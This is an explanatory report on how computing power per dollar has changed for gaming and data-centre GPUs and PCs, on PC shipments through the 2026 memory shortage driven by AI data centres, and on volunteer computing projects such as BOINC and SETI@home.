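The last row is the least meaningful. It uses the figure that NVIDIA advertises for AI, which counts operations on 4-bit numbers and assumes that half the values are zeros the chip can skip. Without that assumption, the figure falls to 494 trillion operations per second. The row above drops the assumption and also adjusts for the shorter numbers, by multiplying each card's operations by the bits in each number (4.4 × 32 for the old card and 494 × 4 for the new one).

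Games depend mostly on ordinary 32-bit speed. The first two rows matter more for running a language model at home, where memory is usually the limit. Without the inflation correction, memory per dollar fell by 9%.

The memory result depends heavily on the choice of card. NVIDIA's RTX 5060 Ti followed a month later, starting at $379 with 8 gigabytes, according to TechSpot. The 16-gigabyte version cost $429. It offers twice as much memory per inflation-adjusted dollar as the GTX 1060 and about as much speed per dollar as the RTX 5070. Matching cards by name would mislead a buyer, because NVIDIA's "60" cards now have the share of the flagship's bandwidth that its "50" cards used to have.

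After inflation, the RTX 5070 gives no more peak 32-bit speed per dollar than the RTX 4070 Super, which came out fourteen months earlier, in January 2024, and reached 35.5 teraflops for $599. The newer card does have more bandwidth. One generation is too short a period to show a trend, because gains vary. According to TechSpot, NVIDIA's GTX 1080 Ti was 70% faster than its predecessor, while the RTX 2080 Ti was only 30% faster than the card it replaced. Launch prices also don't reflect later changes, such as the rise in memory prices in 2025 and 2026.

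### Data-centre GPUs

Data-centre GPUs have become much faster but also much more expensive. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 models that NVIDIA released from 2007 to 2025. Peak 32-bit speed grew 51% a year and launch prices grew 15%, so speed per dollar grew 31% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. At 16-bit precision, speed per dollar grew 41% a year, doubling every 2.0 years. Memory per dollar grew only 9.0% a year, doubling in about eight years, and bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8%, doubling in about nine. The prices are not adjusted for inflation.

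Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure of 2.5 years is similar to Epoch AI's figure for all GPUs, but the two measure different arithmetic. Epoch AI counted ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. From 2020 onwards, Del Sozzo and colleagues take their 32-bit speeds from circuits built for AI, which use a format with fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit numbers.

Two data-centre chips from about the same years as the two gaming cards show a larger gain per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that, in 2025 dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying operations by bits, as in the fourth row of the table, where the gaming cards gained 8.5-fold. Memory grew 17-fold, from 16 gigabytes on the P100 to 270 on the B300, the GPU inside the GB300. That is about 3 times as much per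 dollar, compared with 1.2 times for the gaming cards. One reason is that NVIDIA moved its best data-centre chips to stacked high-bandwidth memory in 2016, while gaming cards kept a cheaper kind.

Data-centre chips have improved faster than gaming cards, but they still cost more for the same amount of computing. *To Store or To Regenerate?* gives a price of $40,000 for NVIDIA's B200, which reaches 2,250 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, or $18 per teraflop. The RTX 5070, a gaming card, reaches 62 teraflops in the same format, at about $9 per teraflop. Dividing each product's price by its memory gives $208 per gigabyte for the B200, which has 192 gigabytes, and $46 for the RTX 5070. The B200's higher price buys a large amount of fast memory on one chip and fast links to other chips like it.

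### Why a price index can fall when prices don't

Government statisticians have a similar problem when they measure inflation, because this year's computer is a better product than last year's. Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025) describes hedonic regression, the method behind many official figures. Statisticians collect the prices and features of many models and estimate how much each feature adds to the price. They can then work out what this year's model would have cost a year ago.

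Suppose a typical PC sold for $1,000 last year and sells for $1,000 this year, but this year's has twice the memory and a faster processor. If the regression estimates that those improvements are worth $400 in last year's prices, the new machine would have cost $1,400 a year ago. The index therefore falls from 100 to about 71 (100 × 1,000/1,400), a 29% drop, even though a typical PC still costs $1,000.

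PC buyers seem to have got much better machines over time for roughly the same money. Shape of Code cites a study by Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, which found that quality-adjusted PC prices fell 27% a year from 1976 to 1999, or about 1,400-fold in total. A later paper found little difference between average PC prices in 1976 and 2002.

Even quality-adjusted price indexes show slower progress than direct measures of speed. The US government's index for personal computers fell at a logarithmic rate of 28.6% a year from 1990 to 2004, so what a dollar bought doubled every 2.4 years. Using direct measures of speed, Nordhaus estimates that it doubled every 1.2 years over nearly the same period.

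One reason for the gap is that the official statisticians priced features instead of performance. An American regression for desktop PCs, used until 2003, included clock speed, memory and whether the machine came with speakers, but no benchmark score. Nordhaus gives more weight to the fact that the other parts of a PC fall in price more slowly than its processor. In late 2005, the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. But in Nordhaus's own rough calculation, leaving out the other parts speeds up the price decline only from 45% to 48% a year over four decades, so they explain little of the gap.

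For CPUs, the gap had closed by 2015–2022. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computing and the official chip index both fell by about 3% a year over that period. That match depends on averaging four benchmark series, one of which shows computing becoming more expensive. The official index they used also covers parts that aren't processors, such as heat sinks.

A price index for whole PCs reflects what households buy better than the cost of a calculation does, but it still doesn't show what they pay. Someone content with the performance of ten years ago can't buy a new PC at the price the index implies, because even a slow computer needs a case, a screen and a power supply. People get most of the gain as a better computer for similar money.

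## Have people kept buying more powerful machines?

PC makers shipped more computers almost every year from the mid-1990s to 2011, and have not matched that year's total since. New PCs kept getting more capable after 2011, but people bought fewer of them and probably kept them longer. In 2026 PC prices rose steeply because data centres were buying so much of the world's memory, and shipments in the third quarter fell by about a fifth.

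### PC shipments since 1995

Shipments are the computers manufacturers send to dealers and customers. They include machines for offices and schools, so they are only a rough guide to what households buy. The longest series of shipment figures comes from the market-research firms Gartner and Dataquest, which Gartner bought in the 1990s.

| Year | PCs shipped (millions) | Change since the previous row |
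|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 59.7 | – |
| 2000 | 134.7 | +126% |
| 2005 | 218.5 | +62% |
| 2011 | 352.8 | +61% |
| 2018 | 259.4 | −26% |
| 2021 | 339.8 | +31% |
| 2023 | 241.8 | −29% |
| 2025 | 270.2 | +12% |

The PC market grew 24% worldwide and 21% in the United States in 1995, according to Dataquest's *Worldwide PC Market Grew 24 Percent in 1995* (1996). From 1995 to 2011, worldwide shipments grew about 12% a year on average and fell only once, in 2001, after the dot-com boom ended.

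Much of that growth came from people buying their first computer. The US Census Bureau found a computer in 37% of American homes in 1997 and 62% in 2003. A family's first purchase is weak evidence of whether they would pay for a faster computer later. By 2013 the bureau found a desktop or laptop in 78.5% of homes. Gartner (2014) gave a figure of 99%, which is very unlikely to be right for all households. It also reported that the number of PCs in use in the United States had started to fall in 2013, while the worldwide number was still growing.

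PC shipments fell 10% in 2013, which Gartner (2014) called the worst decline in the market's history. Gartner said this was because buyers preferred to spend on smartphones and could use tablets for things like watching films and looking up information. Redmond Channel Partner (2014) reported that households were the weaker part of the market.

A year later, CENS's *Global PC Shipments Drop 0.2% in 2014 to 315.9 M. Units* quoted Gartner analyst Mikako Kitagawa, who said tablets were displacing fewer PCs and consumer spending was slowly shifting back to PCs. Shipments then fell another 18% by 2018. Tablets may have started the decline, but they don't explain well why it lasted so long.

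The pandemic interrupted the decline in PC sales. Families that had shared one computer now needed several, because parents and children were working and studying at home. Gartner put growth in 2021 at 9.9%, which implies that about 309 million PCs were sold in 2020, including Chromebooks, cheap laptops that run Google's Chrome OS. Its published totals show a larger rise of 24%, from 275 million in 2020 to 339.8 million in 2021, but the 2021 total includes Chromebooks, which Gartner (2015) had left out. Even with Chromebooks included, sales in the best pandemic year were lower than in 2011.

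Shipments then dropped by 16% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, because so many people had just bought a computer. The total for 2023 was the lowest since 2006.

### How long people keep a computer

Once most people who want a PC have one, makers depend on replacements. If the number of computers in use is steady, then

yearly shipments = computers in use / average life in years

Suppose people use 1.2 billion PCs. If they start replacing each one every six years instead of every four, annual sales fall by a third, from 300 million to 200 million, even though the number of PCs in use stays the same.

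Something like this seems to have happened. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors in 2016 that the average replacement time had lengthened from four years to five or six. By the formula, that would cut shipments by 20% to 33%, and they fell 24% from 2011 to 2016. The match is weaker evidence if Intel calculated the replacement time from sales figures. An executive's remark is also less reliable than a survey that follows the same households for years.

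Owners who wait longer to replace a machine may be satisfied with it or disappointed by the new ones, or they may have less money to spend.

### Did people still want more speed?

Myhrvold's view that software would always absorb whatever speed became available fits the 1990s and early 2000s well. As new uses arrived, a home computer that was fine for letters and spreadsheets struggled with web pages full of pictures, then with video, and a new 3D game could be too much for a three-year-old graphics chip. Existing programs also came to need more computing power, as Larus found with Windows. On this reading, faster machines create their own demand because programmers write for them rather than for the old ones.

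The opposing view is that PCs became good enough. A processor that opens a web page in half a second instead of one second is twice as fast, but few people would pay hundreds of dollars for the difference. Buyers would then choose a lower price, a lighter laptop or a battery that lasts all day over more speed. Or they would keep the old PC and spend the money on a phone.

Digital Trends' 2015 article *Stagnant?* gives the case that people's existing computers are "good enough" and a reply to it. Intel's then-new Core i7-6700K was only about 5% faster than its predecessor in the popular Geekbench benchmark. The magazine *Maximum PC* found the new chip up to twice as fast as an Intel chip from 2008, but the computer with the older chip did better in some tests of home and creative tasks.

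The article replied that this comparison used the wrong chips, since the one from 2008 had cost $999 and the new one $350. For about $1,050, a buyer in 2015 could get an eight-core chip up to 80% faster than the 6700K. Graphics cards were improving by 20% to 40% per generation, and read speeds on the best solid-state drives had risen from about 200 megabytes a second to over 1,500 in five years. This answers the claim that PCs had stopped improving, but not the claim about demand, because the article conceded that most people didn't need so much power.

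The two claims are hard to separate for ordinary PCs because both came true at about the same time. Coyle and Hampton found that CPU speed per dollar grew slowly after 2005, so people who ignored new PCs may have been reacting to small gains. Graphics chips kept improving quickly, so gamers are a better test of whether people will pay for speed when it is available.

Many people have kept buying more powerful machines. NVIDIA's gaming revenue rose from $2.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2016 to $11.4 billion in the one that ended in January 2025, according to its annual reports. PC shipments fell by about 15% over roughly the same period. The revenue overstates gamers' demand for faster cards, since it includes cards bought by cryptocurrency miners and chips for Nintendo's consoles, and it also reflects higher prices. But the higher prices are also evidence of that demand,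 because the RTX 5070 became the most common card among Steam's users even though it cost much more than the GTX 1060 had, after adjusting for inflation.

Console buyers have chosen more powerful machines less consistently. Nintendo's Wii and Sony's PlayStation 3 came out in the same month of 2006. The PlayStation 3 was far more powerful, but it sold about 87 million units, while the Wii, which had motion controls and a low price, sold about 102 million. Even people buying a machine for games could care more about a new way to play than about speed.

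The kinds of computer people choose also fit the "good enough" view. Notebooks made up 80% of the PCs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, going by the figures in Telecompaper's *Global PC shipments slump 21% in Q3* (2026). A notebook usually offers less speed for the money than a desktop, because its chips have to run on a battery and stay cool in a thin case. Smartphone shipments passed a billion a year in 2013, when PC shipments fell by a tenth. So households kept buying computing power, but much of it was in portable devices.

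### Upgrades that Microsoft forced

Some of the strongest PC sales came when Microsoft stopped supporting an old version of Windows. A computer running that version still works, but it no longer gets the usual free security fixes, which is a good reason to replace it even if it is fast enough.

Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014, which pushed its users to upgrade. PC shipments fell 10% in 2013, only 0.2% in 2014, and 9% in 2015. According to Gartner, Dell had gained from customers replacing XP machines, and its shipments fell in early 2015 as those replacements tailed off. The timing fits a forced upgrade well, though weaker competition from tablets may also have helped PC sales in 2014.

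The end of Windows 10 support in October 2025 had a larger effect. Windows 11 officially requires a security chip and, in most cases, a processor from about 2018 or later, so many working PCs could not run it. In late 2024, replacement purchases had not fully picked up, and Gartner (2024) expected them to peak in 2025. Gartner (2026) reported that PC shipments grew 9.1% in 2025, to more than 270 million.

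Households were not the main cause of that growth for most of the year. Gartner (2025) attributed the third-quarter rise in most regions to the end of support for Windows 10, and described consumer demand as subdued, at least for cheaper machines. In North America the rise was only 1.6%, because buyers had bought earlier to avoid import tariffs.

Many owners of 2016 computers waited until support ran out in 2025 to replace them, which suggests that they were not eager for more speed and that the old machines still did what they needed. This fits Myhrvold's third law, that people buy hardware because software requires it, better than his claim that they upgrade whenever computers get better.

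The evidence therefore suggests that everyday PCs have been "good enough" for their users since about 2011, while many gamers have kept wanting more speed. It doesn't show that ordinary buyers would turn down a large improvement, because until recently any replacement PC came with one and they didn't have to decide whether to pay extra for it.

### Why memory became scarce

That changed with the memory shortage. A PC needs two kinds of memory chip. DRAM is the main memory, and NAND flash, used in solid-state drives, stores files even when the power is off. Data centres need both kinds too. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM.

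AI systems need a great deal of memory. The fastest AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking DRAM chips. Micron said in 2024 that this takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. A factory that moves some of its production to high-bandwidth memory therefore makes far fewer gigabytes in total, and PC makers have to compete for what remains. Manufacturers can't quickly add capacity because a new factory takes years to build.

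Data-centre companies also reserve supplies well ahead. In a forecast by IDC, a market-research firm that competes with Gartner, supply agreements and firm AI orders account for about half of available DRAM and flash capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). *Gartner: PC shipments collapse by nearly a quarter* (Kobie, 2026) gives a much lower estimate, with AI using a fifth of DRAM capacity in 2026. The figures may not conflict, because customers can reserve more capacity than they are using. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that some data-centre operators have secured chips before they have the electricity to run them.

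On 3 December 2025, Micron (2025) announced that it would leave its Crucial business, which had sold memory and solid-state drives to consumers for 29 years. It would stop shipping Crucial products by the end of February 2026. The company said that AI data centres had caused a surge in demand and that it wanted to improve supply for "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments".

The announcement concerned products that people buy in shops to build or upgrade a computer, a separate market from the chips inside finished PCs. But it affected memory upgrades, which are a cheap alternative to buying a new PC and can keep an old one useful for several more years. A memory shortage makes both upgrading and buying new more expensive.

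### How much prices rose

Memory prices rose much faster than PC prices. *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels* (Gibson, 2026) cites Gartner figures showing that DRAM cost five times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. IDC estimates, as reported by TechSpot, that DRAM prices rose 47% and flash prices 63% in that quarter alone. Four quarters of 47% growth would multiply the price by about 4.7, so the two firms' DRAM figures are consistent.

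IDC's forecasts imply that the average whole PC would cost about a third more in 2027 than in 2025. In February, IDC (2026) expected shipments to fall 11.3% in 2026 and revenue to rise 1.6%, which would raise the average price by about 15% (1.016/0.887). In the December forecast, prices rise another 15.7% in 2027.

The average price can rise even if no model gets more expensive. If a shop sells ten laptops at $500 and ten at $1,000, the average is $750. If it stops stocking the cheaper one, the average rises to $1,000. PC makers did some of this by putting scarce memory into machines with higher profit margins and dropping cheaper ones.

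Higher memory prices affected cheap machines most because memory is a larger share of their cost. If 16 gigabytes of DRAM goes from $50 to $250, the extra $200 adds 40% to the price of a $500 laptop but only 10% to a $2,000 one. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that memory costs have "decapitated" the low end of the PC market. The pattern is even starker in phones. IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million smartphones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

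### The fall in the third quarter of 2026

IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) put third-quarter shipments at 62.7 million PCs, 20.1% fewer than a year earlier. Gartner counted 55.4 million, a fall of 22.4%. A third firm, Omdia (2026), counted 58.1 million, down 21.2%. The totals differ by up to 7 million machines, but the firms agree closely on how many were lost:

| Firm | Third quarter of 2025 (millions) | Third quarter of 2026 (millions) | Fall (millions) | Fall (%) |
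|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 78.5 | 62.7 | 15.8 | 20.1 |
| Omdia | 73.7 | 58.1 | 15.6 | 21.2 |
| Gartner | 71.3 | 55.4 | 15.9 | 22.4 |

*IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026* (Silva, 2026) gives IDC's figure for 2025, and Omdia's is calculated from its percentage. Gartner's percentage is the largest because Gartner counted almost the same loss from a smaller starting total.

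IDC and Gartner also agree on how much shipments fell at the biggest manufacturers. Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* (2026) reports from IDC's data that the top three shipped 11.6 million fewer PCs than a year earlier. Gartner's figures for Lenovo, HP and Dell add up to the same decline.

IDC's and Gartner's totals already differed in the third quarter of 2022, when IDC counted 74.3 million PCs (The Standard, *Cool demand hurts computer shipments*) and Gartner counted about 68 million. Part of the difference may come from what each firm includes. Gartner counts only desktops and laptops that run Windows, macOS or Chrome OS, which leaves out computers sold with Linux. The firms' estimates for small manufacturers probably differ too.

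All these numbers are preliminary. Gartner later raised its figure for the third quarter of 2025 from just over 69 million to 71.3 million. The fall it reports for 2026 would be about 20%, the same as IDC's, if measured against the earlier figure. So the gap between the two firms' percentages is no larger than an ordinary revision can produce.

### High prices or early stocking?

Dealers had seen the price rises coming and bought computers early, which Gartner noticed at the end of 2025. Shipments grew 4% in the first quarter of 2026, but Gartner (2026) called the growth "artificially inflated" because manufacturers and dealers were stocking up before prices rose. Dealers with full warehouses then ordered less in the third quarter.

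The firms disagree about how much it mattered that buyers had brought purchases forward. IDC says these early purchases played a large part in the third-quarter fall, along with high prices and short supply. Shipments normally rise from the second quarter to the third, but in 2026 they fell 9.1%. Omdia also blames early purchases in its headline. Gartner emphasizes higher prices and scarce parts, and contrasts 2026 with early 2023, when dealers had too much stock.

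Adding quarters together roughly separates the two effects. It removes much of the effect of timing, because a PC that a dealer orders in May instead of August counts once either way. IDC's percentages imply shipments of about 69.0 million in the second quarter of 2026, down from 71.7 million a year before. For the second and third quarters combined, shipments fell from about 150 million to 132 million, or 12%. Including the first quarter, when Gartner's count rose by 2.4 million, reduces the fall to about 7% or 8%.

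If shipments had fallen by 7% to 12% in every quarter, third-quarter shipments would have fallen by 6 to 9 million PCs instead of nearly 16 million. On that basis, early stocking explains roughly half of the third-quarter fall, but the true share is probably smaller. Prices rose during the year and, according to Gartner, buyers faced the full increase only in the third quarter, so the later months would likely have been worse anyway. IDC also found that dealers were worried about holding too much stock, which suggests that customers bought even fewer computers than the shipment figures imply.

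High prices don't explain all of the rest, because the rush to replace Windows 10 PCs had made 2025 an unusually good year. Gartner's growth figure for the third quarter of 2025 implies about 64 million PCs in the same quarter of 2024, before that rush, and the 2026 total is about 13% lower.

Differences between manufacturers also suggest that price mattered. HP's shipments fell 30.9%, which Gartner, cited by Gibson, explains by saying that many HP customers are sensitive to price. Apple's fell only 7.1%, which Gartner attributes to its mainstream MacBooks. Dealer stocking could have affected the two companies differently, but it doesn't obviously explain such a wide gap.

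Forecasters expect PC shipments to keep falling, whereas if early stocking were the main cause of the decline, shipments should recover once dealers have sold what they hold. Kang (2026), in *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026*, predicts a 27% year-on-year fall for the fourth quarter. That figure is exaggerated by dealers already stocking up at the end of 2025, but shipments would still be about 20% below the fourth quarter of 2024. IDC's December forecast is for 255 million PCs in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005. The 2027 figure is 23% below 2025, and dealers' excess stock can't explain a fall that lasts two years.

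### What buyers did when computers stopped getting cheaper

The forecasts suggest that buyers will spend about as much in total as before but get fewer machines. In IDC's February forecast, PC revenue barely changed while shipments fell by more than a tenth. For smartphones, Gangwar reports that IDC expects revenue to rise 1.9% in 2027 while shipments fall 12.6%. Many people seem able to wait, since if everyone needed a new machine every few years, they would pay the higher price and total spending would climb.

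This supports the view that existing computers are good enough, at least for a while. According to Gartner, households found replacements less affordable, and businesses bought selected machines such as workstations instead of replacing whole fleets. Tom's Hardware readers, who care more about fast computers than most people do, said they wouldn't upgrade in the next two years. They chose to answer, so their replies are only weak evidence of what other buyers will do. People who put off a purchase may also still want a better computer but be waiting for lower prices.

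The figures also depend on supply. If manufacturers can't get enough memory, they can't build as many PCs, however much people are willing to pay, so a fall in shipments at a higher price is partly due to the shortage. The people who lose out are mostly those who would have bought the cheapest models. Someone who could afford a $150 phone but not a $250 one goes without a new phone because of their budget, which is little evidence of how much computing power they want.

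Some shops are still selling laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500, and Gangwar reports that IDC advises people to buy now because such deals may not return after the holidays. IDC expects memory to stay scarce through 2027. It expects some relief in the second half of 2028 and a 4% rise in PC shipments that year. AI and server customers are likely to get the new capacity first.

Those dates are uncertain, because IDC has repeatedly lowered its forecasts. In November 2025 it expected PC shipments to fall 2.4% in 2026. Soon afterwards, Tom's Hardware reported that IDC's pessimistic scenario was a fall of nearly 9%, with prices up 6% to 8%. By March, IDC's main forecast was worse than that scenario, at a fall of 11.3% (Ubrani and Reith, 2026, *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%*). In the spring, IDC (2026) thought shipments could fall by as much as 20% in the fourth quarter, but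 they fell that much in the third.

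## How much home computing power sat idle, and how much of it was lent to science?

Most home computing power sat idle. In 1999 and 2005, researchers found that the processors in office and university desktops were 10% to 18% busy on average. Home computers probably use less of their capacity, because they are off for much of the day. Since the late 1990s, volunteer computing projects have let people lend their spare capacity to research. Millions of people tried it, but in 2018 volunteers supplied less than a thousandth of the computing power that the idea's leading advocate thought possible. More than nine in ten of the machines they were using then have since stopped contributing.

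### How busy desktop computers are

In *Feasibility of a Serverless Distributed File System*, Bolosky, Douceur and colleagues (2000) used operating systems' records of processor idle time to measure the load on PCs at Microsoft, where they worked and hoped to store employees' files on one another's desktops. Over 18 days in October 1999, six computers repeatedly sampled machines at random, taking 178,801 load readings from 3,908 machines. The average load ranged from about 13% at night to 18% during the day, but the median was only 1% to 2%.

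A few very busy machines explain the difference. About 9% of the readings showed a processor at 100%, which adds 9 percentage points to the average. The other readings averaged about 7%, which is still too high because answering the request made each PC load extra software. Full load was slightly more common at nights and weekends, so some people had probably left long jobs running. About half the machines belonged to programmers and testers, who run more such jobs than most people.

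Many of these PCs also stayed on most of the time. That summer the researchers tried to contact the company's machines every hour for five weeks, and half of the 51,662 they analysed responded more than 95% of the time.

Huang, Karpovich and Grimshaw, in *Analyzing the Feasibility of Building a New Mass Storage System*, monitored 729 PCs in laboratories and classrooms at the University of Virginia. A program on each machine reported the PC's load every five minutes for 91 days in the autumn of 2005. The processors were 10.28% busy on average, and the combined figure for all the machines mostly stayed between 7% and 18%. On average, 62% of each disk was empty and more than half of the memory was free. Most of these PCs had 2.8 GHz processors, and they were no busier than the office PCs of 1999, which were far slower. But students and programmers use computers differently, so the two studies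 can't show a trend.

Neither study covers homes, and both are old. Fraunhofer USA (2022) estimated that desktop towers in American homes were used for 5.7 hours a day in 2020, up from 5.2 in 2017. If a processor is 10% to 15% busy during those hours and idle for the other 18, it does 2% to 4% of the work it could do around the clock. This is a rough guess, because the 10% to 15% figure comes from offices and classrooms. It also leaves out the graphics card, which provides most of a gaming PC's FLOP/s and does little when nobody is playing.

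People may need all of their processor's speed for a few seconds at a time, so low utilisation doesn't mean that they bought more than they wanted. Between those moments, they could lend the processor to someone else without noticing much difference.

### How volunteer computing works

David Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped found the best-known volunteer project, SETI@home. He then led the development of BOINC (Berkeley Open Infrastructure for Network Computing), the software that most such projects use. Anderson (2018), in *BOINC*, describes how it works:

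1. The owner of a computer installs the BOINC program and chooses one or more research projects.
2. Each project's server splits a large calculation into jobs that don't depend on one another.
3. The owner's computer contacts the server, describes its hardware and downloads jobs that it can handle.
4. It runs them at the lowest priority, so they get processor time only when no other program wants it. A phone waits until it is plugged in and fully charged.
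5. It uploads the results and asks for more jobs.
6. The server gives the same job to a second, unrelated computer and compares the answers.

If the answers agree, the server accepts them. If they differ, it sends the job to a third computer, then to more if needed, until enough answers match or it reaches a limit. Projects need this check because home computers make errors and some volunteers cheat. Volunteers earn points, called credit, for the work their machines do, and some would fake results to climb the rankings.

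Doing every job twice would halve the useful capacity, so BOINC counts how many correct results in a row each machine has returned and checks its work less often as that count rises. Two correct answers can also look unrelated, because processors can round numbers slightly differently and the differences grow over a long physical simulation. For those jobs, the server can send both copies to the same kind of machine.

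This method suits problems that need a lot of computing but little data, such as SETI@home's search for radio signals from other civilisations. Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025) explain in *SETI@home* that each job was 107 seconds of radio data from a narrow band of frequencies, in a file of about a quarter of a megabyte, smaller than most photographs. A signal from a transmitter on a moving planet would drift in frequency, much as a siren changes pitch when it passes, and nobody knew how fast. The home computer typically tried about 123,000 possible drift rates and analysed the data in 15 ways for each, or about 1.8 million passes in all.

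The method works well when a project has many separate jobs and the number finished per day matters more than how soon any one finishes. Examples include testing thousands of molecules as possible drugs and running a climate model many times with slightly different settings. The method works badly for a single calculation in which the processors must constantly exchange data. It is also a poor choice when the files are too big to send to people's homes, a job needs more memory than a home computer has, or the data are confidential.

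### SETI@home, BOINC and Folding@home

SETI@home's founders planned for about 50,000 volunteers when they launched it in May 1999. According to Heise's *SETI@home publishes results from 21 years of distributed computing*, the project had 200,000 within days and 2 million a year later. Anderson (2022), in *A brief history of BOINC*, recalls that at one point volunteers were contributing more than 1,000 years of computer time per day, equivalent to more than 365,000 computers running nonstop.

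The project stopped sending out work in 2020 and published its results in 2025. Home computers had found about 12 billion detections, which are brief bursts of power at a narrow range of frequencies, in data that the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico recorded from 2006 to 2020. Anderson and colleagues removed those that looked like interference from Earth and grouped the rest into about 20 million possible signals. They ranked these by how unlikely each was to be random noise, examined about 1,000 by hand and kept roughly 200, which they are checking with a larger telescope in China. (Heise gives the number left as about 100.)

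Anderson does not expect any of them to come from extraterrestrials. The researchers can still say how strong a signal they would have noticed, because they planted artificial signals in the data and counted how many their methods found.

More home computers would not have removed all of SETI@home's limits. The project covered a band only 2.5 MHz wide because it was difficult to record more data and send it over the internet. Volunteers sped up the first part of the analysis, but the detections were then left for years because, Anderson told Heise, the team did not know how to do the second part until about 2016. They then used a supercomputer in Germany for it.

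Anderson started BOINC in 2002 so that scientists in other fields could recruit volunteers without writing their own software. About 50 projects have used it and contributed to more than 1,000 research papers. One project, Einstein@home, looks for gravitational waves. Another, Climateprediction.net, sent out climate simulations that took some home computers six months to finish.

Volunteer computing was extremely cheap for scientists. In 2018, Anderson estimated that a typical large project cost about $100,000 a year to run and averaged about 1 petaflop. He calculated that renting the same speed from Amazon would cost $42 million a year. The comparison uses a cloud price from a study published in 2010 and leaves out what volunteers spent on their computers and electricity.

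Folding@home began at Stanford University at about the same time as SETI@home and uses its own software. It simulates how proteins fold and move, which helps researchers understand diseases and look for drugs. When it began studying the new coronavirus in early 2020, so many people joined that it reached 2.43 exaflops in April, by the project's own estimate. Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, scored 0.149 exaflops on the standard supercomputer benchmark. This comparison overstates Folding@home's advantage, because Summit's score is for more precise arithmetic on a single large problem that scattered home computers could not have solved together.

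### What volunteers could have lent

In the 2018 paper, Anderson also estimated how much computing volunteers might provide. He started with 2 billion desktop and laptop computers and a peak speed of 3 teraflops for each:

2 billion × 3 teraflops = 6,000 exaflops

He then assumed that 5% to 10% of owners would take part and that their computers would be available 60% of the time:

6,000 exaflops × (5% to 10%) × 60% = 180 to 360 exaflops

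Volunteers were actually providing 93 petaflops, or 0.093 exaflops. The potential was therefore roughly 2,000 to 4,000 times the reality. Dividing the totals by the number of machines shows where the shortfall came from:

| | If 5% took part | If 10% took part | Actual, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 million | 200 million | 0.7 million |
| Average speed supplied by each | 1.8 teraflops | 1.8 teraflops | 0.13 teraflops |
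| Total | 180 exaflops | 360 exaflops | 0.093 exaflops |

Most of the shortfall came from the number of machines, which was 140 to 290 times too small. Even if all 700,000 devices had been PCs, they would have been only about one in 2,900 of the world's PCs. Each machine also supplied, on average, only about 7% of the computing power assumed in the estimate. This is partly because the estimate uses peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach, and partly because not every machine lent a graphics chip. By Anderson's figures, the volunteers' CPUs could have supplied only about 12 of the 93 petaflops, so graphics chips must have supplied most of the total.

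The estimate is too high for several reasons. Three teraflops was the speed of a new PC with a decent graphics card. Most PCs had only the graphics built into the processor, which on Intel's mainstream chips of the time peaked at about 0.4 teraflops. The 60% availability applies to people who leave their computers on to help. At Fraunhofer USA's figure of 5.7 hours a day, availability would be 24%.

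The participation rate is the least reliable number, because it applies only to people who have heard of volunteer computing. It seems to come from research by David Toth, who described BOINC to students at a small American college and asked whether they would run it. According to Anderson's later summary, about 5% said they definitely would and another 10% to 15% said they might, but saying so is much easier than leaving a computer running for years.

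If the average PC could reach only 0.5 teraflops and was available 24% of the time, participation by 5% to 10% of owners would provide between 12 and 24 exaflops. That is still about 130 to 260 times what volunteers supplied. These lower hardware assumptions make the shortfall much smaller, but they don't change the lack of volunteers. Folding@home's best month reached 26 times the 2018 figure, but this was about 1% of Anderson's estimate.

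### When the decline began

In an essay last updated in April 2026, Anderson writes that BOINC has fallen from "a high of maybe 700K" computers to 60,000. He says it had levelled off by "maybe 2007" and has declined ever since. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, which reports about 700,000 devices active when it was written.

The journalist Nicola Jones reported in *Computer sharing loses momentum* (2014) that BOINC had 245,000 active users, down from a peak of about 350,000 in 2008. Anderson's 2018 paper puts the number of volunteers at about 200,000, which works out at 3.5 devices each, or 700,000 in total. The 350,000 users of 2008 would have matched that total if they had lent two devices each. The number of devices could therefore have stayed about the same for a decade while volunteers left, as long as those who remained kept adding computers and phones.

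This is a guess, and Anderson admits he kept no records. The 2018 figure deserves more weight than the essay's date, because he published it at the time instead of recalling it years later. Most likely, the number of volunteers peaked around 2008 and nearly all of the fall in the number of machines came after 2018.

### Why people stopped lending

Anderson had always assumed that most people would run BOINC if they knew about it. Looking back, he lists drawbacks that can outweigh the wish to help: the computer runs hot, its fan may get louder, the electricity bill may rise noticeably, and there is at least a perceived security risk.

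The electricity bill has probably become a better reason to refuse to lend a computer's idle time. An Intel Pentium III of 1999 drew about 30 watts at most, so keeping it busy added little to the cost of running a computer that was already on. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, an extra 25 watts all year costs about $37. In a 2026 desktop, a Ryzen 7 9700X and an RTX 5070 can together draw about 340 watts, according to the manufacturers' specifications, but only a small fraction of that when idle. If lending both adds 300 watts, the yearly cost is about $450. The newer machine does far more science for the money, but its owner is paying for work that benefits someone else.

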